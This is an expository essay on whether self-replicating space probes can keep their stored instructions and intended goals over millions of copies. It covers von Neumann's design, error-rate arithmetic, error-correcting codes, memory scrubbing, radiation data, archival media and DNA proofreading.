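# Reliability and goal fidelity of self-replicating machines over astronomical timescales

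## Self-copying machines and the four things that must stay the same

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, can build a working copy of itself from materials it finds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s. Astronomers and engineers later took up the idea as a cheap way to explore the galaxy, since the builders would pay only for the first probe. That probe would fly to a nearby star, mine its asteroids, build more probes and send them on to further stars. The engineer Ellery points out in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the probes would keep spreading even if the civilisation that launched them had disappeared.

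Anyone planning such a launch would want to know whether the machines will still work after millions of years of copying, and whether they will still do what their builders wanted. Some terms help keep these two questions apart. The *description* is the stored set of instructions for building and running a replicator. It includes the *policy*, which is the rule, explicit or learned, that determines what the machine does in each situation. *Goal fidelity* is how closely a machine's behaviour follows the policy its builders intended, and *goal drift* is a change in what a machine pursues that its original policy would not justify. A *generation* is one step from parent machine to offspring, and a *lineage* is a chain of machines from the first one to a given descendant.

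The hardware for self-replicating machines is still incomplete, though the logic is much further along. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) reports that Ellery's group had 3D-printed electric motors as a step towards a replicator for the Moon, but had not yet printed active computing devices.

### Von Neumann's design

A machine that builds another machine seems to need to be the more complicated of the two, since it must hold a full plan of the product as well as the tools to carry it out. This makes self-copying look impossible, because the machine's plan of itself would have to include a copy of that plan, which would have to include another copy, and so on without end.

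Von Neumann escaped the regress by dividing the work among three parts, which Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, sets out in a compact notation. A constructor, A, reads a description φ(X) of any machine X and builds X. A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller, C, starts B, then starts A, then attaches the new description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose. Together they do this:

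A + B + C + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

Nothing stops X from being the machine A + B + C itself. Call that whole machine M, put it in place of both the builder and X, and the line shortens to

M + φ(M) → M + φ(M)

so the product is a second machine with its own description attached. The regress has gone because the machine uses its description twice. The constructor treats it as instructions, and the copier treats it as plain data, to duplicate symbol by symbol. The description therefore never has to contain a description of itself. Living cells handle DNA in the same two ways: they copy the whole of it before they divide, and they read parts of it to make proteins.

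Von Neumann considered having the machine inspect its own body and copy what it finds. According to Taylor, von Neumann's main objection was that probing a working machine can set off its active parts and change what is being inspected, whereas a passive string of symbols does not change when a copier reads it.

A builder can add any further machine D to the description, and the offspring will then include D as well. In a space probe, D would be the telescopes, the transmitters and much of the policy that directs them, which is most of what the builders launched the probe for. If an error changes only the part of the description that covers D, the offspring has an altered D′, its description also specifies D′, and it reproduces as well as its parent did. An error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, so the error isn't passed on. Copying therefore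 weeds out many of the faults that damage copying, but not faults in the machine's purpose. Von Neumann wanted changes to D to be inherited because he hoped that such machines would evolve to do harder tasks, but these changes are the central difficulty for a builder who wants the millionth machine to act like the first.

Von Neumann completed a detailed design only for an idealised world, a flat grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. One machine with its description needed about 200,000 cells, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work, and no computer of the time could run it. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* presents a working version that Pesavento built forty years later, with some simplifications. It is a universal constructor on the grid that can copy its own description. The grid has no friction or radiation. *From Idea to Reality* notes that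 the design also lacks an energy supply and any means of self-maintenance, so outside damage would easily disable it. Von Neumann showed that a copy need not be simpler than its parent, which leaves open how often a real machine would make a bad copy.

### Four places for an error

Take a hypothetical probe whose policy includes the rule "mine only asteroids less than 10 kilometres across". The rule can fail in four ways.

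The stored description may change. Suppose it limits a probe to mining asteroids up to 10 kilometres across, with the 10 stored in binary as 01010. If a cosmic ray flips the first digit, the number becomes 11010, which is 26. The probe and every descendant that inherits the change will then mine asteroids up to 26 kilometres across.

The computation that reads the description may go wrong even when the description is intact. For example, the memory still holds the size limit of 10 kilometres, but a faulty circuit compares the numbers wrongly and the machine accepts a 40-kilometre asteroid. If the circuit fails during copying, it can also introduce an error into the offspring's memory.

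The physical machine may differ from its description. For example, an offspring may have a sound memory and processor but measure every asteroid at half its true size because the parent cut the range finder's lens badly. Comparing the parent's memory with the offspring's would show no difference.

Last, the policy may give an unwanted result in a situation its builders did not foresee, even if no part has broken and the rule's wording has not changed. For example, the probe could reach a star where the only small bodies are another civilisation's inhabited stations, each less than 10 kilometres across, and its sensors could class them as asteroids. Or the probe could learn from experience, and after a hundred star systems its learned category "asteroid" could cover things the builders would have left out.

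Much of the disagreement about replicators arises because people have different items on this list in mind. Ellery's case for reliable probes rests mainly on codes that protect the stored description. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, predicts a fabrication error catastrophe, in which inaccurate machines build still less accurate ones until copying stops. A perfect memory would not by itself rule out that failure or settle the question of policy. Ellery holds that a probe needs a high degree of autonomy to cope with different star systems, and he suggests storing its control networks in read-only form so that it cannot learn to depart from its instructions. That would stop the networks from changing, but it would not show how they will respond to a place unlike any the builders planned for.

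The four should also be kept apart because the least reliable one largely determines how often copying fails. Call the chances of failure per copy p₁ for the description, p₂ for the computation, p₃ for the physical machine and p₄ for the policy. If the failures are independent, a copy is sound with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), and for small values the total chance of failure, p, is close to p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄. If a builder reduces p₁ to one in a hundred billion billion but p₃ stays at one in a thousand, the machine still fails about once in a thousand copies.

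### From years to copies

How small p has to be depends on how long the process runs and how many copies it takes. In Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012), a probe travels 10 to 20 light years at a hundredth of the speed of light and then spends 1,000 years replicating, so each hop between stars takes 2,000 to 3,000 years.

Estimates for the whole galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years across, vary with the speed of the probes and the length of the stops:

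- The astronomer Michael Hart put the time at 650,000 years for travel at a tenth of light speed, with an upper limit of 2 million, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026).
- The physicist Frank Tipler's range for self-replicating probes, as *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* reports it, runs from 4 million to 300 million years.
- The upper limit in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) is also 300 million years. It applies to probes that move hardly faster than the stars themselves, which drift past one another at about 30 kilometres per second.

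Spreading between galaxies takes longer still. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models machines that do this at a tenth of light speed, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. They would have reached half of the universe by today if more than about one galaxy in a million had produced them. For civilisations that settle and stay, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could pursue fixed goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

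The number of copies does not follow directly from the number of years. A probe bound for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would fly for 25 million years at a tenth of light speed without copying itself once. Its memory could decay throughout the flight, but no copying errors could occur. Probes travelling within a galaxy would stop to copy themselves far more often, and published counts of their generations need careful interpretation.

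Ellery calculates that replicators could fill the galaxy in 24 generations, with 424 billion machines. His formula is N = Σ(1 + r)ⁱ, summed from i = 1 to 24, where r is the number of offspring each machine builds per generation. With r = 2, the sum is 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3²⁴, or 423.6 billion. The base is 3 because each parent survives and builds two more machines in every generation, so the first machine ends up with 48 offspring. Ellery's companion paper gives the population as (1 + r)ⁱ, without the sum, and still reports 424 billion, but 3²⁴ is only 282 billion. If parents survive, 282 billion is the better count of machines in existence, because the sum counts each survivor again in every generation. The two figures differ by a factor of 1.5, which is too small to affect anything below.

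The 23 or 24 generations are the rounds of doubling and tripling needed to make enough machines for every star. If each probe stops at a near neighbour, many more copies lie between the first machine and one on the far side of the galaxy. Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, writes that spreading through the galaxy requires copying fidelity over only 23 generations. But his typical hop is 10 light years (100 years at a tenth of light speed), so 24 hops reach just 240 light years from home. To cross 100,000 light years in 24 hops, each probe would have to fly more than 4,000 light years, passing many usable stars.

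That second number is much larger. Ellery puts the local density of stars at 0.004 per cubic light year, which implies a typical spacing of about 6 light years. A lineage that moves 5 light years at a time needs 20,000 hops to cross the galaxy. Barlow allows hops of up to 100 light years, which would reduce the number to 1,000, though each probe would then spend 10,000 years in flight.

### The error rate a builder can tolerate

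Let p again be the chance that one act of copying produces an altered machine, and suppose that this chance is the same every time and that the errors are independent. One copy is sound with probability 1 − p, and n copies are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The risk of at least one error is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A builder who accepts a total risk R can solve this for p, which gives p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). When R is small, p is very nearly R divided by n. For a total risk of 1%:

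| What must stay free of error | Copies (n) | Tolerable error rate per copy (p) |
|---|---|---|
| A lineage of 24 generations | 24 | 4 in 10,000 |
| A lineage crossing the galaxy in 100-light-year hops | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A lineage crossing the galaxy in 5-light-year hops | 20,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| A machine that replaces itself every 1,000 years for a trillion years | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
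| A whole population of 424 billion machines | 424 billion | 2 in 100 trillion |

The top and bottom rows describe the same 24 generations of growth, yet their tolerable error rates differ by a factor of nearly 18 billion. A builder could easily pick the wrong row. Suppose the builder aims for 4 errors in 10,000 copies because growth takes 24 generations. If the probes then travel from neighbour to neighbour across the galaxy, only about one lineage in 3,000 will arrive unaltered. A rate of 5 errors in 10 million would be low enough for that journey, but in a population of hundreds of billions it would produce well over 100,000 faulty copies, many of which would make copies of their own.

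*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives a still larger count of about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, in a runaway where the machines consume the galaxy. Keeping the total risk of an error to 1% would then allow at most one error in 10⁴⁹ copies. The probe count is best treated as an upper bound, because dividing the mass of the Milky Way among 10⁴⁷ machines leaves each with a few hundredths of a gram.

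The applicable row depends on the harm the builder fears. For someone who wants a working telescope at one distant star, the lineage that leads there matters, and a few failures elsewhere matter little. If a single altered machine could multiply and do damage, every copy in the population matters. Carl Sagan feared that kind of divergence when he argued with Tipler in the early 1980s. Ellery replies with a count of 23 generations, which describes a single lineage. At 4 errors in 10,000 copies, the chance of an altered machine at the end of any one lineage is no more than 1%. But if altered machines copy themselves as fast as sound ones, nearly 2 billion of the 282 billion machines alive after 24 rounds would carry an error.

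The same formula applies inside a single machine, with operations in place of copies. Von Neumann estimated that the human brain's 10 billion neurons, each firing about 10 times a second, fire some 2 × 10²⁰ times in 60 years. If one misfire were fatal, the error rate could be no higher than about one in that many firings. He doubted that neurons are nearly that accurate, and concluded that the brain must be able to keep working despite errors. A replicator can also tolerate errors, since p includes only those that get past every check and repair. The raw rate, at which radiation flips bits and tools cut parts to the wrong size, can be far higher than p if the machine catches nearly all of the faults before it passes them on.

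## Keeping the stored description intact

Error-correcting codes let a machine correct errors in its memory before they accumulate. They add extra symbols to the data so the machine can recover the original after a limited number of errors.

### Repetition and Hamming codes

The probe's 10-kilometre limit on asteroids is 1010 in binary. The simplest code stores each digit three times, as 111 000 111 000, and the machine reads each group by majority vote. If a cosmic ray turns the first group into 011, the vote still gives 1, but two or three flips in the same group give the wrong digit. If each copy flips with probability q, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, which is close to 3q² when q is small. If q is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million.

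In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben cite the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* as a living example of repetition. It survives extreme radiation and carries four to ten copies of its genome. They also call repetition highly inefficient, since even the weakest version triples the storage needed.

The Hamming (7,4) code protects the same four digits with three extra bits instead of eight. It numbers the positions of a seven-bit word from 1 to 7. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in one group of positions:

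- group 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

With 1010 in the data positions, the check bits are 1, 0 and 1, and the stored word is 1011010. Suppose radiation flips position 6, changing the word to 1011000. Group 1 still contains an even number of 1s, but groups 2 and 4 now each contain an odd number. Adding the labels of the two failing groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, and the machine flips that bit back. Without the repair, it would read the data as 1000 and reject any asteroid more than 8 kilometres across.

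The method can correct one flip because every position belongs to a different combination of groups, but it fails when two bits flip. If positions 5 and 6 both change, groups 1 and 2 fail their checks and the labels add up to 3, so the machine changes the bit at position 3, which was correct. The data then reads 0100, a limit of 4 kilometres.

A code can correct more errors when its valid words differ in more positions. If any two valid words differ in at least d positions (a minimum Hamming distance of d), the code can correct e errors per word as long as 2e + 1 ≤ d, because a word with e errors is still closer to the original than to any other valid word. Triple repetition and Hamming (7,4) both have d = 3, so both correct one error per word, but repetition adds 200% to the storage while the Hamming code adds 75%.

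### Errors that come in bursts

Both codes work best when errors are scattered, but radiation often causes them in clusters. A single particle can flip several neighbouring memory cells, and *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) warns that such clusters can undermine error correction. *Commissioning and Performance of the LHCb Upstream Tracker* (2026) reports 10,404 radiation upsets in the settings of a particle detector at CERN over three months, and 341,529 flipped bits, or about 33 bits per upset.

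Reed-Solomon codes cope with bursts because they work on whole numbers instead of single bits. They treat the data as points on a curve and store extra points from the same curve. For example, if the data are 3 and 5, at positions 1 and 2, the straight line through them gives 7 and 9 at positions 3 and 4, so the machine stores 3, 5, 7, 9. If the third number later turns into 20, the other three still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points. The machine can therefore identify the 20 as an error and restore the 7.

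Practical codes use more complicated curves and a form of arithmetic that keeps every value within a fixed number of bits. A code with 2e check numbers can correct any e wrong numbers, however wrong they are. If each number is an 8-bit byte, a byte counts as one error whether one of its bits has flipped or all eight have.

Ellery and Eiben describe the version in the standard for spacecraft communications, which uses blocks of 255 bytes, 223 for data and 32 for checks. It can correct 16 wrong bytes per block, so it can repair any unbroken run of damage up to 121 bits, and it adds only 14% to the storage. It can't correct 17 flipped bits in 17 different bytes, so the standard combines it with a second code that removes most of the scattered errors. Engineers can nest any number of codes this way. According to Ellery and Eiben, the resources needed grow linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

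### Shannon's theorem

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how little redundancy a good code needs. His noisy-channel theorem applies to storage as well as to messages, since reading a memory after a thousand years is like receiving a message through a thousand years of noise. Every channel has a capacity C, the amount of data that each stored symbol can reliably carry. For a memory cell that flips with probability p, the capacity in bits is

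C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

As long as the data per cell stays below the capacity C, some codes can make the chance of error as small as the builder likes, provided the blocks are long enough. Above C, no code can do this. If a tenth of all cells flip, C is 0.53, so a builder needs slightly less than two cells per bit of data, however low the target error rate. With repetition, the number of copies needed keeps rising as the target gets stricter.

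Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not show how to build them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) notes that the best modern codes come close to the Shannon limit.

The theorem assumes that the noise follows known statistics that do not change, and that the circuits that encode and decode make no mistakes. Even then, the chance of error can be made as small as one likes, but not zero. The basic version also assumes that each error is independent of the others, which is a fair assumption for stray particles but not for larger accidents. Forethought points out that if a meteor hits a computer, no error-correcting code inside that computer can save the data.

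Long-term storage also depends on discrete symbols. Suppose a machine stores the limit of 10 kilometres as a level of 10 volts, and each copy adds a random error of about 0.05 volts. The next machine has no way to detect that 10.05 volts is wrong, so it copies that level and adds its own error. After the 20,000 copies needed to cross the galaxy in short hops, the typical error is 0.05 × √20,000, or about 7 volts. If the machine instead stores the number in binary, with 0 volts for a 0 and 1 volt for a 1, it can round each level to the nearer value before copying it. Rounding removes any error smaller than half a volt, so a digit changes only if the noise exceeds that in one step. If the noise follows a bell curve, that happens less than once in 10²³ copies of a digit.

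Almost all AI systems already run on discrete numbers, and Forethought adds that a digital computer can simulate an analogue one to any precision. Ellery's design for a lunar replicator is a partial exception, because it stores its program in digital magnetic memory but uses a 3D printer to turn that program into analogue neural circuits. An error-correcting code would protect the memory but not the connection strengths in the printed circuits.

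### A petabyte for a billion years

Finnveden calculated how well the simplest error-correcting code could preserve a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years. He assumes 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. This rate comes from IBM studies of ordinary computers in the 1990s, which found about one error a month in 256 megabytes of memory. The machine stores N copies of each bit and, once a day, resets all N to the majority value. This regular reading, correcting and rewriting is called scrubbing.

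With three copies, the machine loses a bit only if two of the three flip on the same day. There are three ways to choose the two, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²². Multiplying by 3.65 × 10¹¹ days and 8 × 10¹⁵ bits gives about 2 million lost bits. With five copies, three must flip on the same day, which can happen in ten ways. With seven, four must flip, which can happen in 35 ways.

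| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that defeat the vote | Expected failures in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 million |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Five copies therefore give the whole petabyte a 99.99% chance of surviving without a single error.

The daily reset provides most of the protection against errors. Without it, each bit would flip about 5.5 times in a billion years. If 0s and 1s flip equally often, the chance that a given copy of a bit ends up wrong is 49.999%, and a vote among such copies is hardly better than tossing a coin. Shannon's formula gives each cell a capacity of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. Even an ideal code would therefore need more than 4 billion cells for every bit of data, so adding copies on the same ageing medium would not help in practice.

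With five copies, the number of failures grows with the square of the interval between scrubs. A machine that scrubbed once a year instead of once a day would have about 13 failures on average.

When scrubbing is regular, the number of copies rises very slowly with time and with the amount of data. Let B be the number of bits, D the number of scrubs, q the chance that a copy flips between two scrubs, and N = 2k + 1 the number of copies. A vote fails if k + 1 copies flip, and there are never more than 4ᵏ ways to choose them. The expected number of failures is therefore at most

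B × D × q × (4q)ᵏ

To keep this below a target ε, the builder needs

k ≥ log(BDq/ε) / log(1/4q)

The number of copies needed grows only logarithmically with storage time and data size. At Finnveden's error rate, each extra pair of copies reduces the expected number of failures by a factor of about 20 billion. Seven copies would be enough to store a thousand petabytes for a trillion years, with about 5 × 10⁻⁹ expected failures.

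A model of ordinary disk drives gives similar results on a human timescale. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* calculates that data on two mirrored disks lasts 32 years on average if nobody checks for hidden faults, and about 6,100 years if the system scrubs the disks three times a year. The second figure falls to about 600 years if one fault makes the next ten times more likely.

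Such lifetimes are too long to confirm by observation. *Keeping Bits Safe* considers a much easier task, keeping a petabyte for a century with a 50% chance that every bit survives. Each bit would then need a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. To test a system for that, a buyer could fill a thousand of them with data, wait a year and look for about five flipped bits. The test would cost ten times as much as the system, and five flips are too few to establish whether the bits have the required half-life.

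In the late 2000s, researchers at CERN wrote large files to the laboratory's storage systems and checked them over six months. *Keeping Bits Safe* converts the permanent damage they found into a half-life of at most 200 million years per bit. Finnveden's error rate implies a half-life of about 130 million years for a bit with no protection. Most of the CERN systems stored redundant data, yet their bits lasted hardly longer than his unprotected ones. Software bugs and linked hardware faults probably explain much of why the redundancy helped so little. Finnveden's calculation leaves these out, so his result is best read as applying only to random flips.

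### What the redundancy costs

Finnveden adds a second layer of protection by keeping stores in five different places, in case an accident destroys one. Each store holds five copies, so 24 of the 25 copies, or 96% of the storage, would be redundant. A reader of his calculation asked whether this would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against rivals that used their storage more freely. The reader also wondered whether even a civilisation without rivals might accept some risk of drift for ten times as much usable storage.

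Finnveden agreed that keeping 25 copies of every bit a civilisation ever produced would take a lot of resources. But only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, need that many copies, and storing those takes few resources. He also doubted that carelessness about errors would give a civilisation a competitive advantage. Cancer rarely helps an animal compete, and random errors might likewise split a civilisation into factions that a united rival could conquer.

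The reply is convincing for replicators, whose crucial file, the description, has to be intact. A probe's star maps and old observations would still be usable with a few wrong bits. The objection is also much weaker if the builder chooses a better code. With the spacecraft Reed-Solomon code, daily scrubbing and Finnveden's error rate, the expected number of failures in a petabyte over a billion years would be about 10⁻¹¹⁸. Some other kind of failure would come first, so a figure that small has no practical meaning. The code would need 14% more storage instead of 400%, and five such stores would take up less than six times the original data instead of 25 times.

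### Memory errors in space

Finnveden's error rate comes from computers on the ground, where the atmosphere stops most cosmic radiation. Bits stored in space flip far more often. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) cites a rate of about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ flips per bit per day, recorded over three years in commercial memory chips on the JASON-2 satellite. At that rate, a 40-megabyte program would suffer more than 150 flips a day. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) uses 10⁻⁶ for commercial memory in low orbit. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes an AI chip for satellites, gives only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for low orbit, and 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ for one modern type of chip in the higher geostationary orbit when the Sun is quiet. The low-orbit figures differ by up to a factor of 2,000, and differences between chips probably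 explain much of that.

Finnveden's method can handle all of these error rates. The last column of the table below gives the number of copies that, with daily scrubbing, would keep the risk of any error in the petabyte under 1% for a billion years.

| Setting | Flips per bit per day | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, Finnveden's rate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 |
| Low orbit, lowest estimate | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 |
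| Geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 |
| Low orbit, JASON-2 record | 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 |
| Low orbit, highest estimate | 10⁻⁶ | 11 |

An average rate can mislead, however, because radiation comes in storms. The Mars Express orbiter counts the bit flips in its memory, and *Detection of visible-wavelength aurora on Mars* describes how such counts rise and fall smoothly with the solar cycle and jump when the Sun emits a burst of energetic particles. According to *Safe-NEureka*, an extreme solar event can push the rate in geostationary orbit to one flip per hundred bits per day. At that rate, a day without scrubbing would damage most blocks of the spacecraft Reed-Solomon code beyond repair. Scrubbing every hour would reduce the expected loss for the whole petabyte to about 0.005 blocks over the day. A probe near a star should therefore scrub more often when its error count rises.

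Scrubbing is already routine in harsh environments. The LHCb team reads the detector's settings back every 30 seconds and rewrites them if they have changed. *Control and read-out of the HEPD-02 tracking system onboard CSES-02 satellite* (2025) describes a satellite instrument that continuously checks the memory that configures its main chip and rewrites any part that has changed. The instrument's designers found that the circuit can remain stuck in an invalid state even after its memory is corrected, so another computer detects this and resets it.

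Standard error correction can also fall short. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Google describes firing a proton beam at its AI chips. The attached memory, which has built-in error correction, produced one uncorrectable error per 44 rad on average. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the dose behind shielding in low orbit at about 150 rad a year, which implies three or four uncorrectable errors per chip per year. The built-in codes are adequate for a data centre that can restart a failed job, but a description that must last for millions of years needs stronger ones.

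All of these figures come from Earth orbit or laboratories. A probe would spend most of its life between the stars, where the radiation is different.

### Media that last without repair

A probe that shuts down for a long flight cannot scrub its memory. It would need a medium that keeps its data unattended, and such media depend on energy barriers. Each stored bit sits in a stable state, and heat occasionally gives it enough of a jolt to escape. By the Arrhenius law, the chance that it has escaped after time t is

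P = 1 − exp(−t/τ), with τ = (1/f₀) exp(ΔE/k_BT)

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, T the temperature, k_B Boltzmann's constant and f₀ the number of jolts per second. de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, allowed one error in 100,000 bits, which an error-correcting code can easily repair, and a billion jolts per second. To last a million years, the barrier must be 63 times the thermal energy k_BT. For a billion years it must be 70 times. As with repetition, a thousandfold increase in time costs little, because time again enters through a logarithm.

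To test whether data could last a million years, engineers heat a sample and use the same law to convert hours in an oven into years at room temperature. De Vries and colleagues buried tungsten lines in silicon nitride and kept them at 473 kelvin (200 °C) for an hour. They saw no damage, which by this law implies that the lines would last well over a million years at room temperature. But another sample survived an hour at 848 kelvin, which by the same law implies 9 × 10²⁹ years, a result the team called highly unlikely.

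An oven test shows how fast heat alone would erase the data, if a single process with one barrier causes the loss at every temperature. Data that can decay through a series of smaller steps may disappear much sooner than the test indicates. The test can also underestimate how long data will last, because barriers usually shrink as a material heats up. It cannot reveal damage that heat does not speed up, such as erosion or an impact. When de Vries and colleagues heated their samples further, the protective layer cracked, and oxygen probably reached the tungsten through the cracks. They concluded that erosion and fractures might limit the disc's lifetime far more than the slow spread of tungsten atoms, which their test measured.

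The same caution applies to the best-known recent medium, Microsoft's Project Silica, which writes data into glass with very short laser pulses. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology*, the method now works in borosilicate, the glass used in kitchen cookware, as well as in more expensive fused silica, and the data should last at least 10,000 years. Dumé (2026), in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years*, reports that the team repeatedly heated the glass to 500 °C and inferred that the data would survive 10,000 years at 290 °C. Storage in the cold of space should be gentler, but the project's leader, Richard Black, acknowledges that the estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. A 12-centimetre square of fused silica can hold 4.8 terabytes, so a petabyte would fill about 210 plates. Black (2026),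 in *Project Silica*, lists among the advantages of glass that the data needs no copying or scrubbing, and adds that the research phase is complete.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures*, chose a medium that is easier to read. They etched QR codes, with built-in Reed-Solomon error correction, into the surface of fused silica and read them with an ordinary microscope. A disc would hold only 2.85 gigabytes, so a petabyte would need about 350,000 discs. They also mention earlier work on glass with projected lifetimes of billions of years, and describe DNA as having a very high storage density and a theoretical lifetime of thousands of years.

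Glass plates that last 10,000 years would survive the 2,000 to 3,000 years that Barlow allows for each hop between stars. A probe could carry the description on these plates, restore its working memory from them on arrival, and write a new set for each offspring, so within the galaxy no single plate has to last a million years. A flight to Andromeda, at 25 million years, would take 2,500 times as long as the plates last.

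## Copying the description and checking the copy

A probe that reaches a new star with its description intact still has to give each offspring a correct copy. A well-designed probe would read its description, correct any errors, write the result into the offspring's blank memory, then read that memory back and compare it with the original. If the two differed, it would erase the copy and try again, starting the offspring only once they matched. Retrying takes time but passes on no error.

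Ellery's design for a lunar replicator uses a copying head that scans the parent's magnetic memory and writes the same pattern into a blank array. Reading this kind of memory erases it, so the machine must write every bit back, and a fault during copying could damage the parent's description as well as the offspring's. Ellery also suggests a read-only alternative, core rope memory, in which a wire stands for 1 if it runs through a magnetic ring and for 0 if it runs around it. Reading cannot erase this memory, but the parent would have to weave a new rope for each offspring, and any weaving mistake would be a copying error. The published sequence of steps ends when the data reaches the offspring and includes no comparison with the original, so the accuracy of the copy depends on the error-correcting codes alone.

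### How cells check their copies

DNA stores a cell's instructions as a sequence of four kinds of chemical base, A, C, G and T. The bases sit on two paired strands, with A opposite T and C opposite G. Before a cell divides, it separates the strands, and the enzyme DNA polymerase builds a new partner for each by adding one matching base at a time.

A matching base binds more tightly than a wrong one. If the two binding energies differ by ΔG, the smallest fraction of errors that this difference alone allows is

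f₀ = exp(−ΔG/RT)

where T is the temperature and R the gas constant. According to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*, the pairing energies of DNA would give about one error in a hundred, which corresponds to a ΔG of about 12 kilojoules per mole at body temperature. The polymerase does much better because its active site fits the shape of a correct pair. *Fidelity of DNA replication* puts its error rate at one in 10,000 to 100,000 bases. A wrong base also slows the enzyme down, which gives the end of the new strand time to move to a second site that cuts the error off. The polymerase then fills the gap again. This proofreading reduces the number of errors by a further factor of 100 to 1,000.

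Another set of proteins then detects mismatched pairs that proofreading missed. A mismatch does not show which strand is right, so the bacterium *E. coli* uses chemical tags to distinguish them. As *The Symmetrical Wave Pattern of Base-Pair Substitution Rates* explains, the old strand carries tags at certain places and the new strand does not have them yet, so the repair proteins replace the untagged strand. The cell soon tags the new strand too, and the repair proteins can then no longer distinguish the two. Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time monitoring of replication errors’ fate*, followed more than 20,000 copying errors in living *E. coli* under a microscope. Many mutations came from errors that the repair proteins had found but failed to fix before the new strand was tagged. A replicator can avoid this problem by marking the original permanently.

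*Stability across the Whole Nuclear Genome* compares cells with and without mismatch repair in yeasts, a plant, roundworms and chickens, and finds that the repair reduces errors by a factor of 50 to 130. The table below applies these figures to a human cell, which copies 12.8 billion bases each time it divides. The table measures energy use in molecules of ATP, which carry energy in the cell. Remaking a discarded base takes about two.

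| Stage | Errors per base afterwards | Errors per division | Extra energy per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing energy alone | 1 in 100 | 128 million | none |
| Shape of the polymerase | 1 in 100,000 | 128,000 | none |
| Proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 1,280 | 2 ATP for each base cut off |
| Mismatch repair | about 1 in a billion | 10 to 26 | 2 ATP for each of several hundred bases |

The two new cells share the remaining errors, so each receives between 5 and 13. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* makes the same calculation with a factor of 1,000 for mismatch repair, well above the measured range, and arrives at about one error per cell.

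Mismatch repair uses the most energy per correction because it replaces a long stretch of DNA to fix a single base. At a thousand ATP per error, it would use about 1.3 million ATP per division. Preparing the 12.8 billion bases takes about 26 billion ATP, so the repair adds only roughly 0.005%.

### Kinetic proofreading

An enzyme that tests each molecule once cannot have an error rate below f₀. Two independent tests would reduce the rate to f₀², or one error in 10,000 instead of one in 100. In *Kinetic proofreading* (1974), the physicist John Hopfield described how an enzyme can make the tests independent by using energy.

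The enzyme first binds a molecule, and wrong molecules tend to fall off. The enzyme then uses energy to push the bound pair into a new state from which the pair cannot easily return. From there, the molecule can either become part of the product or fall off by a separate route, and wrong molecules again fall off more often. Without the energy, each step would run backwards as easily as forwards, so wrong molecules could enter by that separate route and skip the first check.

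Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976), in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, tested this on an *E. coli* enzyme that attaches the amino acid isoleucine to a carrier molecule used in making proteins. The enzyme sometimes attaches valine, a slightly smaller amino acid, by mistake. Without proofreading, it would use one ATP per finished product with either amino acid. With proofreading, it should use far more ATP per finished product with valine, because it would discard most of the attempts after using ATP on them. The enzyme also breaks up wrong products after releasing them, which would have distorted the measurement, so the team added a protein that binds and protects finished products.

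The enzyme used 1.5 ATP per product with isoleucine and 270 with valine, so two in three isoleucine attempts succeeded, but only one in 270 valine attempts did. Proofreading therefore reduced errors by a factor of 180. The first binding step already favoured isoleucine by 100 to 1, so the overall error rate was about one in 18,000.

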